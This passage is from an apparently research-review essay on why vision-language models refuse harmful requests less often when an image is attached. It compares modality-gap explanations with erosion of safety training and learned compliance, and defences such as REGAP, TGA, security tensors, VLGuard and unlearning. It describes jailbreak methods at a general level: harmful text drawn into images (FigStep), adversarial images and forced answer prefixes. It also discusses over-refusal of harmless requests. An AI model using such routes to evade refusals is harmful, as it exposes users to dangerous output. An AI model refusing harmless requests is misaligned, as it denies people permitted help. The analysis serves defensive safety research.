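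A second method of narrowing the gap had mixed results. Huang and colleagues designed MoCa, which rescales and shifts the image tokens after every layer using values learned in training. In their tests, it lowered LLaVA-1.5's MIR only from 3.37 to 3.16. In Yang and colleagues' tests, MoCa reduced the unsafe rate on HADES photographs to 50.8%, slightly lower than the rate with REGAP (pretraining), which narrowed the gap much more. However, MoCa's average unsafe rate was 48.0%, higher than that of REGAP (pretraining), and it made the model less safe on FigStep and on the combined images from MM-SafetyBench.

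### Results on other models and on ordinary tasks

Yang and colleagues also trained ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4 with the penalty. They used a quarter of ShareGPT4V's original data to save computing power, and less of MiniGPT-4's because some was no longer available.

For ShareGPT4V, the average unsafe rate fell from 39.5% to 30.6%. This removed about a third of the excess over the same text-only average of 12.4%, roughly twice the share removed for LLaVA. The largest drop was on HADES requests with generated pictures, from 62.3% to 37.7%.

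MiniGPT-4 connects its image encoder to the backbone with a Q-Former, a more complex module that passes on far fewer image tokens. Its average on HADES fell from 54.4% to 30.1%, but most of that improvement came from the adversarial images, where the rate fell from 59.5% to 14.8%. With the other two types of image, the rate fell by 11 and 17 points. Attackers build adversarial images by adjusting pixels until a particular model gives harmful answers, and the images often work less well on other models. If Yang and colleagues did not build new ones for the retrained model, the drop on adversarial images may be weak evidence about the gap.

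MiniGPT-4 could not follow the instructions in MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, which Yang and colleagues suggest may be due to the missing data. Its lower unsafe rate on HADES could therefore partly reflect poor answers. Yang and colleagues read all the answers from both models to check that they were reasonable, but reported benchmark scores for ordinary tasks only for LLaVA.

Performance on those tasks fell slightly. The published average over ten benchmarks dropped from 49.6 to 48.5, although the ten individual scores average 47.1 and 46.5. The largest drop, from 58.2 to 55.6, was on TextVQA, which tests whether a model can read text in images. The score on MMStar, whose questions require looking at the image, rose from 32.6 to 35.2. So there is no clear sign that the penalty erased much visual information from LLaVA's image tokens.

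None of these benchmarks tests whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the results could reflect a general increase in refusals. That explanation is less likely here than for the steering methods because the penalty, unlike a refusal direction, uses only ordinary captions and no examples of refusal.

The preprint has only one version, dated 30 May 2025, so its inconsistencies in the number of models and the averages have not been corrected. Later training methods target hidden states rather than input tokens.

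### Harmful text drawn inside an image

The penalty had almost no effect on LLaVA's answers to FigStep, though it removed 16% of the excess on MM-SafetyBench's typographic images. FigStep turns each harmful question into the heading of a list inside the image, and the typed text only asks the model to fill in the list. To refuse, the model has to read the words in the picture and treat them as it would typed ones.

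The penalty pulls the image tokens for every picture towards the average word of its caption, so the word "bomb" drawn in an image need not end up any closer to the typed word. The FigStep result is therefore evidence against the general distance between images and text being the main cause of these failures. It leaves open the narrower explanation that the harmful part of a picture doesn't produce the internal signal that the same words would produce as text.

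*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) argues for this narrower explanation. It found that in Qwen2-VL, image tokens showing something dangerous fell outside the region where the backbone represents unsafe concepts, and that any danger signal they carried weakened from layer to layer. The paper concludes that the backbone can recognize unsafe content but receives too weak a signal from the image. Its method strengthens that signal in selected tokens, without moving image tokens as a whole closer to text.

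However, being close to the matching text does not guarantee that an image will be refused. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) rendered jailbreak prompts as images at different font sizes and measured how close each image was to its own text. Four recent VLMs gave harmful answers more often at font sizes where the image was closer to the text, the opposite of the relationship that Yang and colleagues report. Legibility probably explains this, because a model cannot follow instructions that are too small to read. The distances also came from separate embedding models, not the VLMs, so they measure whether an image conveys its text rather than how far image tokens lie from text tokens.

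Moving the harmful words in these prompts into an image did not weaken refusals on any of the four models. The prompts succeeded at least as often when typed as when drawn, and on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 they succeeded much more often when typed.

ShareGPT4V is an exception on FigStep, where its unsafe rate fell from 46.9% to 35.1% with the penalty. The smaller gap may have helped the model recognise the requests in the images as harmful, or the model may have become worse at reading them. Its TextVQA scores with and without the penalty would help distinguish these explanations.

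## Training image states to match caption states

REGAP (pretraining) moves image tokens towards text in general, so a picture of a gun may not end up near the word "gun". Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained for that closer match. They argue that a VLM that refuses toxic text fails on a toxic image with the same meaning because the backbone's hidden states for a picture differ too much from its states for a description of the picture, so the layers that trigger refusal don't detect the harm.

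### The same harm in words and in pictures

Xu and colleagues used 20,531 images in seven categories and paired them with text of the same meaning. They measured the defence success rate, which is the share of toxic inputs that do not lead to a toxic answer, with LLaMA-2-7B as the judge. Higher is safer. Averaging their seven categories gives these rates, in per cent:

| Model | Backbone alone, text | VLM, text | VLM, image |
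|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral-7B) | 33.8 | 33.0 | 0.9 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 23.5 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat (Qwen-7B) | 75.9 | 74.6 | 4.6 |

The VLMs handled toxic text almost as well as their backbones did, so training on images had not erased that ability, but the ability did not carry over to images.

The test asks the model to describe what is toxic in an image, and the categories include alcohol, cigarettes and knives. Many developers would want a model to describe a picture of a wine bottle. VLMs also train on many captions, so part of the difference may come from a learned tendency to describe any picture.

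### Finding the layers that trigger refusal

To find where refusal begins, Xu and colleagues applied the model's output vocabulary to the last token's hidden state at every layer. This gives a provisional prediction $P_j(x)$ for the next word $x$ at layer $j$. They then calculated how much each word gained from one layer to the next:

$$D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}$$

The model was instructed to apologise if the input was toxic. The refusal layer for an input is the first layer at which an apologetic word, such as "sorry", gains more probability than any other word.

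The measure's weakness is that it counts a rise in a word's probability from one in a billion to one in a million as a large gain, even though the model is still very unlikely to use the word. But two other results support the choice of layers. The last token's attention to toxic words peaked in those layers, and blocking that attention lowered the defence success rate more there than in any other group of five layers.

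Other methods locate refusal at different layers in other models. Xiao and colleagues looked for layers where adding a refusal direction made the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests. They found them mainly at layers 19 to 30 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20 to 48 in Gemma-3-12B.

### How far a picture lies from its description

Xu and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the image tokens at each layer, did the same for the matching text, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two averages. In the refusal layers, this similarity was well below the CLIP similarity of the same pairs.

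CLIP is a poor standard of comparison here because cosine similarities from two different models have no common scale and CLIP has its own modality gap. A more informative test would be whether a picture's states are closer to those of its own description than to those of other pictures' descriptions.

An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers added the average text state to every image token at a group of five layers. The models then defended against many more toxic images, and the effect was largest in the refusal layers. However, the addition both moves the image tokens towards text and supplies the harmful content in a form the backbone already refuses, much as typing out a caption would. The result therefore shows that refusal can start from image positions, but not that the picture's own states contained the harm in a displaced form.

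### Text-Guided Alignment

Text-Guided Alignment (TGA) trains on LLaVA's ordinary data, with 558,000 images for the first stage and 665,000 for the second. It pairs every image with a caption written by LLaVA-1.5-13B and the most relevant text that a retrieval model finds in a collection of about 1.16 million.

At each training step, the model first processes the caption by itself, and its hidden states become a fixed target. It then processes the retrieved text, the image and the instruction together. Let $C_j$, $I_j$ and $R_j$ be the average states at layer $j$ for the caption, the image and the retrieved text. With $s_j = \cos(I_j, C_j)$ and $r_j = \cos(R_j, C_j)$, the loss over $N$ layers is

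$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(-s_j + \log\big[1 + e^{-(s_j - r_j)}\big]\Big)$$

The first term pulls the image towards its caption. The second asks the image to be closer to the caption than the retrieved text is, so that the model uses the retrieved text as a guide without copying it. The gradient shows how they combine:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}}{\partial s_j} = -\big[1 + \sigma(r_j - s_j)\big]$$

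where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The pull towards the caption never disappears, and it is strongest when the retrieved text fits the caption much better than the image does. TGA adds this loss to the usual one for predicting the answer.

The first stage trains only the projector, and the second trains all parameters. The loss applies to every layer, although the analysis singled out particular ones. Applying the loss only to the refusal layers would test whether those layers matter as much as the explanation requires.

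TGA trains the backbone to represent a picture the way it represents a text description. It relies on the backbone's existing refusals of harmful text instead of teaching refusal, so it needs no images labelled as harmful. However, the collection of retrieved texts includes 5,000 toxic sentences written by Vicuna-13B. When the model receives a picture of a gun, retrieval might put a toxic sentence about guns into the prompt, and the model could refuse because of that sentence.

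An ablation suggests that retrieved text is not the main reason for TGA's improved safety. Giving retrieved text to LLaVA-1.5 made little difference to its safety, and a version of TGA without retrieval was still safer than LLaVA-1.5.

### Results by type of harm

The table gives defence success rates in per cent. All three VLMs use Mistral-7B as their backbone. Unlearn-FigS is a VLM trained on text to unlearn harmful answers.

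| Type of harm | Mistral-7B, text | LLaVA-1.6, image | Unlearn-FigS, image | TGA, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 27.45 | 1.05 | 8.76 | 20.65 |
| Blood | 12.31 | 0.56 | 4.27 | 9.48 |
| Insulting gestures | 43.18 | 0.78 | 16.98 | 22.73 |
| Alcohol | 32.52 | 0.25 | 14.31 | 17.92 |
| Cigarettes | 22.57 | 0.17 | 10.10 | 17.29 |
| Guns | 52.46 | 1.95 | 21.42 | 30.83 |
| Knives | 45.91 | 1.22 | 18.55 | 29.42 |

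With TGA, the rate for images was between 53% (insulting gestures) and 77% (blood and cigarettes) of the rate for text. Compared with LLaVA-1.6, TGA closed about 62% of the average difference between images and text. REGAP (pretraining) closed 15% on average, but its tests used quite different requests and judges.

TGA still failed on almost four toxic images in five. Some of these failures reflect the weak backbone, which failed on two thirds of the toxic text. The images may also be hard to classify, since a filter that Xu and colleagues trained to detect toxic images caught only 40.22% of them.

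The captioning defence ECSO averaged 19.0% over the seven categories, compared with 21.2% for TGA. These results are close, as expected if TGA makes pictures behave like captions.

TGA also helped with harm that the picture alone does not show. On SIUO, 30.77% of its answers were safe, compared with 21.56% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On FigStep, it defended against 17.44% of the attacks, compared with 0.60% for LLaVA-1.6. REGAP (pretraining) had almost no effect on LLaVA's answers to FigStep, so matching pictures to their own descriptions may defend better against attacks written in an image than moving all pictures towards text.

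(The published results for role-play jailbreaks are probably a copying error. They are identical to the figures in the filter comparison, and most of them equal the averages for ordinary toxic images.)

TGA did not reduce performance on ordinary tasks. Xu and colleagues compared it with a version of LLaVA-1.5 that they trained on the same backbone. TGA scored 71.7 on the image questions in ScienceQA, compared with 67.9 for LLaVA-1.5, and 34.6 on MM-Vet, compared with 32.9. The two models scored within 0.3 points of each other on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there, and on SEED-Bench, a large multiple-choice test. As with the earlier methods, the benchmarks don't focus on harmless inputs that look dangerous, such as a picture of a chef with a knife.

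### Matching meaning or matching distributions

REGAP matches images to text in general at the backbone's input during pretraining, while TGA matches each image to its own caption at every layer, including the layers where the model begins to refuse.

The explanations behind them predict different effects for a blank image attached to an explicit request. If refusal weakens because image tokens lie outside the distribution of text, a blank image should weaken it much as a photograph does. But if the cause is the backbone's failure to recognize what a picture means, a blank image should have no effect, since it has no meaning and the harm is in the text.

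The blank-image results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe contradict the second prediction. A failure to match meaning better explains weaker refusals on toxic pictures with harmless text, which Xu and colleagues tested. The two explanations may well account for different failures.

TGA could still help with blank images. If the model represented a blank picture the same way it represents the words "a plain white background", the picture should affect refusal no more than that phrase would. Testing TGA on VLSafe with blank images would show whether training on ordinary photographs carries over to them.

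Training TGA with every caption assigned to the wrong image would also test whether its benefit depends on meaning at all. Xu and colleagues trained on 100,000 examples and damaged some captions by replacing them with those of other images or deleting parts of them. With 20% of the captions damaged, the defence success rate fell only from 18.57% to 17.03%, which they rightly present as robustness to errors. If the rate stayed high with every caption mismatched, TGA would be working mainly by making images look like text in general.

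### What a caption leaves out

If every image state matched its caption state perfectly, the model could not distinguish two photographs with the same caption or answer questions about details the caption left out.

TGA avoids this because it compares only averages. Each image token at a given layer is the average plus a deviation, $I^k = \bar{I} + e^k$, and the loss depends only on the direction of $\bar{I}$. The deviations can still carry the colour of a car or the words on a sign, and the ordinary answer loss rewards the model for keeping these details. TGA scored 28.9 on the part of MM-Vet that tests reading text in images, compared with 22.5 for the LLaVA-1.5 version.

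The same limit applies to safety. If the caption for an image of a crowded street doesn't mention the gun in one corner, TGA trains the image states to match a harmless description.

### Security tensors and other targets

Later methods mostly train the model to refuse harmful images directly, while trying to reuse what it learned from text. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, kept all the model's weights fixed and trained an addition to its input. The visual version is a pattern added to every preprocessed image. The text version is a block of 100 or 300 artificial tokens placed between the image and the user's words.

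They trained each version on 1,000 examples. In 400, a harmful picture accompanies a harmless-sounding question, and the correct answer is a refusal. Another 400 pair similarly worded questions with harmless pictures, and the last 200 are ordinary image questions. The model has to keep its original answers for the harmless examples.

The table shows the share of harmful inputs refused and then the share of harmless inputs refused, in per cent.

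| Model | No defence | ECSO | Visual tensor | Text tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 24.84 / 0.25 | 68.86 / 9.00 | 84.23 / 7.75 | 81.89 / 0.50 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 18.95 / 0.50 | 51.15 / 11.75 | 64.54 / 5.75 | 65.56 / 1.75 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.70 / 0.00 | 37.25 / 14.50 | 49.51 / 6.25 | 51.98 / 1.50 |

The text tensor lowered MM-Vet scores by at most 1.6 points. It also worked on kinds of harm absent from training, with Llama refusing 92.71% of the privacy violations.

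Without the similarly worded harmless questions in training, the text tensor made Llama refuse 91.25% of such inputs, because it had learned to react to the wording rather than the picture.

Li and colleagues argue that the tensors activate safety mechanisms the backbone learned from text. In Llama, hidden states for harmful and harmless text separated at about layers 9 to 20, while those for pictures did not. Adding a tensor changed the states for harmful pictures much more than those for harmless ones, and the difference grew in roughly the same layers. This fits their account, but they had trained the tensors to produce refusals only for harmful pictures, and a newly learned rule for doing so might also act in the middle layers.

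In LLaVA-1.5, the text tensor comes after the image tokens. Those tokens can attend only to earlier positions, so the tensor leaves their hidden states unchanged. Refusals of harmful inputs still rose from 7.70% to 51.98%. A model can therefore learn to refuse many harmful images without the hidden states of its image tokens moving closer to those of text.

Two other methods change the training target or the data. *DAVSP* (2025) trains a visual prompt to move the last input token's state along a harmfulness direction, so the training supervises the model's internal state as well as its answer. *SEA* (2025) replaces real images with synthetic embeddings, so developers can train refusals for image inputs using only text data.

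*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes TGA as "completely eliminating the modality gap", which overstates TGA's results. Its own method uses text to estimate a boundary beyond which the model refuses, rather than trying to match captions. Training then moves unsafe image inputs across that boundary and keeps harmless ones where they are. A lower limit ensures that unsafe inputs move far enough to cross, and a softer upper limit keeps them from moving too far.

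They report that MMAligner raised the average refusal rate for unsafe image inputs to 99% across four VLMs, with less than a 2% loss in usefulness. In their earlier comparison, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision refused only about 80% of the same requests when given as plain text. MMAligner probably does more than restore the refusals lost with images, since a perfect match to text would have left these two models at around 80%.

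## The rival explanation that safety training is missing or was forgotten

MMAligner's results suggest that training can do more than match images to text. In two rival explanations, training is the cause of the weaker refusals. One is that visual fine-tuning, which teaches a backbone to answer questions about images, erodes the refusals the backbone had already learned. The other is that developers included too few harmful requests with images in the safety training.

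If erosion were the whole cause, the VLM would also refuse fewer plain-text requests than its backbone did, and adding an image would make no further difference. If the image training data lacked refusals, text-only refusals could survive, and adding refusals to that data should solve the problem. The modality gap also leaves text-only refusals intact. Testing a VLM on plain text can therefore show whether erosion happened, but it cannot distinguish missing data from a modality gap.

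### Text-only refusals after visual fine-tuning

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave the same text-only requests to three VLMs and their original backbones. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model did not refuse, with the backbone's figure before the VLM's. In the middle column, the request also told the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's". XSTest contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

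| Backbone → VLM | AdvBench | AdvBench, told how to begin | XSTest, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.28 → 6.45 | 69.42 → 78.27 | 9.5 → 26.5 |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.38 → 2.12 | 49.81 → 74.23 | 5.5 → 10.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat → MiniGPT-v2 | 0.00 → 19.04 | 7.50 → 22.50 | 3.0 → 16.5 |

Safety training eroded in all three models, which also became more willing to answer harmless requests. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 74.0% for Vicuna, so visual fine-tuning made the model more compliant in general.

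Harmful training data explains only a little of this. A safety classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data. Retraining the 7-billion-parameter model without them lowered its rate on harmful XSTest requests from 26.5% to 22.5%, still well above Vicuna's 9.5%.

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered out of the training data the text and images that their classifiers flagged as unsafe. They then used LLaVA's method to turn Llama-2-Chat-7B into a VLM. Its unsafe rate on text rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while its average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and languages stayed at 51.4%.

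The 54.4% combines two very different results. On SorryBench, a set of unsafe requests, the rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. On WildJailbreak, which contains jailbreak prompts, it rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. The published average implies that WildJailbreak supplied nearly nine tenths of the prompts. In Zong and colleagues' two AdvBench columns, jailbreak-style prompts also produced the larger increase for both LLaVA models. Visual fine-tuning seems to leave many refusals of plain requests in place but make them easier to overturn.

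### How much of the difference erosion explains

Let $U$ be the unsafe rate. The difference between a VLM with an image and its backbone without one has two parts:

$$U_{\text{VLM}}^{\text{image}} - U_{\text{backbone}}^{\text{text}} = \big[U_{\text{VLM}}^{\text{text}} - U_{\text{backbone}}^{\text{text}}\big] + \big[U_{\text{VLM}}^{\text{image}} - U_{\text{VLM}}^{\text{text}}\big]$$

The first bracket measures erosion, and the second measures what changes when the image is added. The comparison requires the same harmful requests throughout. Lee and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 96.2% on image inputs, but those inputs came from different benchmarks than the text inputs, so the 42-point difference from the text rate is not the effect of the images alone.

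VLSafe gives a better estimate for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's unsafe rate was 1.91% with text alone and 61.53% with images. Even if its backbone, Vicuna, had refused every request, erosion of safety training could account for at most 1.91 points of the rate with images. In tests by Xu and colleagues, VLMs handled toxic text almost as well as their backbones did but failed on toxic pictures, which also suggests that erosion explains little of the failure on images.

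This calculation may still understate the role of erosion. Suppose a model refuses a request when some margin $m$ is above zero, visual fine-tuning lowers the margin by $e$, and an image lowers it by $s$. Every request with

$$e < m < e + s$$

gets a refusal in plain text and an answer with the image. The calculation attributes all of these to the image, although those with $m > s$ would still have been refused if fine-tuning had not lowered the margin. LLaVA-1.5-13B shows why this matters. Fine-tuning raised its rate on plain AdvBench requests by less than 2 points, but by 24 points when the request told it how to begin.

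A VLM with a frozen backbone, such as MiniGPT-4, avoids the problem because its text-only refusals cannot erode. MiniGPT-4's developers trained only the connection between the image encoder and the language model. In the tests by Li and colleagues, both blank images and harmful photographs still raised its unsafe rate, so an image can weaken refusal without any erosion. The increases were much smaller than LLaVA-1.5's, which is consistent with erosion making LLaVA more sensitive to images, but the two models differ in many other ways.

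The layer-freezing experiment by Lee and colleagues also suggests that erosion is only part of the cause. They kept layers 6 to 14 fixed during visual fine-tuning because earlier research had linked these layers to refusal. The unsafe rate fell from 58.6% to 41.3% on text, but only from 97.3% to 91.5% on image inputs. (The starting rates differ slightly from those in their main experiment.) Freezing earlier or later layers lowered neither rate. However, when the unsafe rate starts at 97%, the model could improve greatly internally while its answers barely change.

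### The reply that the backbone still separates harmful text

In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) attribute weaker refusals to the images themselves rather than to erosion of safety training. They compared how three LLaVA models and their language-model backbones represented harmful and harmless instructions in the final layer. In t-SNE plots, the two kinds of instruction formed separate groups in the backbones and stayed mostly separate in the VLMs when there was no image. When an image was included, the groups overlapped almost completely.

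The text-only plots support the claim that visual fine-tuning leaves the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests largely intact, though a model can represent harm without refusing it. The refusal rates from Zong and colleagues are more direct evidence. LLaVA-1.5-7B still refused about 94% of the plain AdvBench requests, and the larger version refused about 98%. MiniGPT-v2 refused only 81%, so the case against the rival explanation is weaker for that model.

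The overlap in the plots with images has a simpler explanation. Guo and colleagues averaged the states of all text and image tokens, and they paired each image with both a harmful and a harmless instruction. If the image comes first in the prompt, its tokens cannot use information from the text after it, so their states are identical for both instructions. With $m$ image tokens, $n$ text tokens, and $\bar{t}$ for the average text state, the difference between the two overall averages is

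$$\frac{n}{m+n}\,\big(\bar{t}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{t}_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 image tokens. With 30 text tokens, averaging over all the tokens shrinks the difference to about 5% of its size in the text tokens, so the points would nearly coincide even if the image had no effect on how the model represents harm. Using the last input token's state would have been better.

Other results in the same paper are more useful. The researchers tested several language models on VLSafe's written requests alone, and VLMs on the requests with their images. Mistral-7B had an attack success rate of 13.2% on the text, and LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B had 15.4% with images. If the two tests used the same scoring rule and version of Mistral, visual fine-tuning and the image together made almost no difference. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 0.7% on the text, while LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, which uses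 the slightly older Llama 3, had 46.9% with images. Both VLMs belong to the LLaVA-NeXT family, so the effect of an image seems to depend heavily on the backbone and how it learned to refuse.

### Refusals missing from the image data

A lack of safety data doesn't by itself explain why text refusals fail on images. Models apply what they learned to many inputs outside their training data, so something must stop refusals from carrying over. It could be the distance between images and text, in which case missing data and the modality gap are parts of one explanation. Or the model could have learned from its image data to always answer when there is an image, which is the only one of these explanations that rivals the modality gap.

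There is strong evidence that training can make models refuse harmful requests that come with images. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, whose training set has 2,000 images and about 3,000 requests with answers. Some of the images are harmful, and each harmless image is paired with both a harmful and a harmless request. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on this set and 5,000 ordinary examples cut the attack success rate from 90.4% to 0% on FigStep, and from 87.5% to 0.9% on harmful requests with harmless images.

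Lee and colleagues found that the effect can be specific to images. When they mixed VLGuard into the visual fine-tuning of their Llama-2 model, its unsafe rate was 3.1% on image inputs and 44.8% on text, the reverse of the usual pattern. This suggests that image inputs are not inherently difficult to refuse, at least after the backbone has seen examples, but it does not show why refusals were weak before that training.

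In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of VLGuard matter. They replaced its images with random harmless ones, removed the explanations from its refusals, or left out the harmless requests. In every case, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate stayed below 0.2% on MM-SafetyBench and at 0% on FigStep. The main exception was LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3. After it was trained with the random images, 38.4% of FigStep attacks succeeded.

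They then removed harmful content altogether. They took 2,000 conversations about medical images, replaced one answer in each with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request", and added 5,000 ordinary examples. The table shows attack success rates (%) before and after this training.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 96.37 → 5.60 | 100.00 → 0.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 97.80 → 1.79 | 99.80 → 0.00 |
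| Yi-VL-6B | 93.51 → 3.57 | 99.60 → 3.20 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 99.88 → 2.61 | 100.00 → 0.00 |

Refusals made up 28.57% of the training examples. Wang and colleagues argue that a model that couldn't tell which requests were harmful would have refused about that share of all requests, giving an attack success rate of about 70%. Instead, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused most harmful inputs and still answered 99.9% of a sample from its original training data. They conclude that the model had a "compliance bias" because the responses in its image data had almost always followed instructions. In their view, it had not forgotten its safety training or lacked examples of harmful images.

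The comparison with harmless inputs is too easy. The 5,000 ordinary training examples came from the same dataset as the harmless sample, so the model had been trained to answer such questions. On MMInstruct, a different set of harmless image questions, it refused 11.6%. MM-SafetyBench and FigStep also have unusual formats, such as a list with empty items to fill in. The model may have learned to refuse image requests that look unlike its ordinary data. FigStep images about baking a cake would test this, because they are harmless but have the same format.

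The judge also counted any answer with a refusal phrase as safe. Training covered only the refusal sentence and not the end of the answer, so the model usually continues after refusing. In the published examples it continues with reasons for the refusal, but the rates do not measure how often harmful content follows instead.

The content of safety data also seems to matter more than Wang and colleagues suggest. When they made refusals of harmless requests 2% of the data in LLaVA's full visual fine-tuning, the attack success rate was still 58.9% on MM-SafetyBench and 99.4% on FigStep. Raising the share to 5% did not help. In the equivalent experiment by Zong and colleagues, VLGuard made up only 0.3% of the data and reduced the FigStep rate to 0%. So refusals of harmless requests can restore safety when they are common, but refusals of harmful requests work with far fewer examples.

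### A learned bias or a displaced state

Compliance bias and the image-induced shift may describe the same change inside the model. Suppose the model refuses when its hidden state's position along a refusal direction $r$ is above a threshold $\tau$, and an image moves that position down by $s$. With $h$ for the text-only state, the model refuses the image version when

$$r \cdot h - s > \tau$$

Training on refusals could lower the threshold for image inputs to $\tau - s$. The model would then refuse exactly what it refused in plain text, even though the shift remained. Successful refusals on medical images are therefore compatible with a shift along the refusal direction. If those refusals are really selective, they are evidence against the stronger claim that images destroy the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

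The explanations differ on where $s$ comes from. If it comes from the distance between image and text tokens, it should already exist after the projector is trained, before visual fine-tuning changes the backbone. If the backbone learned it from thousands of compliant answers, it should appear during visual fine-tuning and grow. Measuring the shift at checkpoints throughout training would test this directly, but Wang and colleagues measured only answers.

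Some results suggest that the modality gap and missing or forgotten safety training both contribute. MiniGPT-4's backbone was frozen, so it could not learn to comply from image data, yet images still weakened its refusals. REGAP (pretraining), which trains the projector on captions without any refusals, removed 39% of the increase in unsafe answers on HADES photographs, a result that learned compliance alone does not predict. Neither finding explains why training on a few thousand refusals with images nearly eliminates the problem on FigStep, where REGAP (pretraining) had almost no effect on LLaVA.

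### Text-only safety training that reaches images

If image inputs put the model in states that safety learned from text does not cover, then safety training on text alone should not help with images. Three experiments tested this, with conflicting results. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses or successful attacks before and after text-only training. Judges and test sets differ between rows, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

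| Training | Text inputs | Image inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues, refusals | 6.45 → 0.00 | 90.40 → 87.00 (FigStep) |
| Lee and colleagues, preferences | 64.7 → 40.9 | 95.4 → 90.8 (average of three benchmarks) |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, unlearning | 16.22 → 6.00 | 75.69 → 7.52 (Jailbreak in Pieces) |

In the last row, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to stop producing harmful text, a method known as unlearning. Their training objective has three parts:

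$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}} + \ell_{\text{refuse}} + \ell_{\text{normal}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ is the usual loss on a harmful answer. Because of the minus sign, training raises this loss and makes the harmful answer less likely. The second term makes a refusal more likely, and the third keeps answers to harmless questions close to the original model's. Training used only text examples and changed only the language backbone.

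Jailbreak in Pieces puts the harm in the image and uses generic text, such as a request to explain how to make the objects shown. After safety training on text, the unsafe rate on miniJailbreakV, another set of attacks with images, fell from 37.5% to 1.79%. LLaVA-1.6 improved by similar amounts. The image encoder and projector stayed fixed, so the image tokens entering the backbone were the same as before. Safety training on text reduced harmful answers to images despite the distance between image tokens and text at the input.

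This refutes the claim that safety learned from text cannot carry over to image inputs, but not the weaker claim that ordinary text refusals often fail to carry over. In the test by Zong and colleagues, the answer rate fell only from 87.5% to 85.1% even for harmful requests paired with harmless images. Many of these requests stated the harm in the text, so a failure to understand the image is unlikely to be the main reason for the small drop.

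The training mix may explain that failure without a modality gap. Zong and colleagues combined the text-only safety data with 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples, in which the model answers questions about images. Refusals appeared only in the text-only data, so the model could have learned to comply whenever an image was present. Chakraborty and colleagues used no images in training, so their model had no such pattern to learn. But the preference data in the second row contained no images either, and training on it still transferred poorly.

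Unlearning may transfer better because it affects what the model writes as well as how it processes the request. It makes harmful continuations less likely even after an answer has begun. In one example, the model began a sentence about manufacturing the drug equipment in a picture and ended it by saying that it could not assist. If the method usually works this way, it blocks harmful answers without strengthening the weak refusal at the last input token. Measuring the probability of a refusal at the first token of the answer would show whether unlearning strengthens that early refusal or only acts later.

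A general increase in refusals could also explain some of the improvement. Accuracy on ordinary image questions barely changed, from 68.2% to 68.5%, but the quality score for answers to harmless text questions fell from 0.49 to 0.31. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous. They also did not compare unlearning with ordinary refusal training on the same text, a comparison that would isolate the effect of penalising harmful answers.

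### What answers from commercial models can show

Outside researchers usually cannot see the hidden states of commercial models, but they can compare answers to the same request with and without an image. For $N$ requests, let $b$ be the number that the model refuses in plain text but answers with the image, and $c$ the number for which the opposite happens. The change in the answer rate is

$$\frac{b - c}{N}$$

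A change near zero can mean that the image had no effect, or that it weakened some refusals and strengthened others. Publishing $b$ and $c$ separately would show which. In the blank-canvas test by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's attack success rate hardly changed, which fits either case.

The same canvas made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more likely to refuse. Safety training with many images could produce this result, just as VLGuard made the Llama-2 model refuse image inputs more often than text. Claude could still have a modality gap that shifts it towards refusal, or one that training compensates for. Both companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

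Controls such as filler text and captions can rule out some explanations, but a habit learned from image data and a displaced hidden state can produce the same answers in all of these tests. Providers may also use separate filters on inputs and outputs, so a refusal might not come from the VLM.

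## The corrections compared on one example and in other groups' tests

CMRM, ShiftDC, JRS-Rem and ReGap (drift correction) all change the hidden state of a request that comes with an image, but they make different assumptions about how the image affected that state. An example with only two coordinates makes these differences easier to see.

### Four corrections to the same state

Suppose the first coordinate measures refusal, with higher values making a refusal more likely, and the second measures drift away from text. All the numbers and directions in this example are invented. A harmful request has the state (4, 0) as plain text, (2, 5) with a blank image and (1, 6) with the real image. The text states the harm, and for simplicity a caption leaves the state at (4, 0). The image-induced shift is therefore

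$$(1, 6) - (4, 0) = (-3, 6)$$

CMRM, at strength 1, adds the difference between the text-only state and the blank-image state:

$$(1, 6) + [(4, 0) - (2, 5)] = (3, 1)$$

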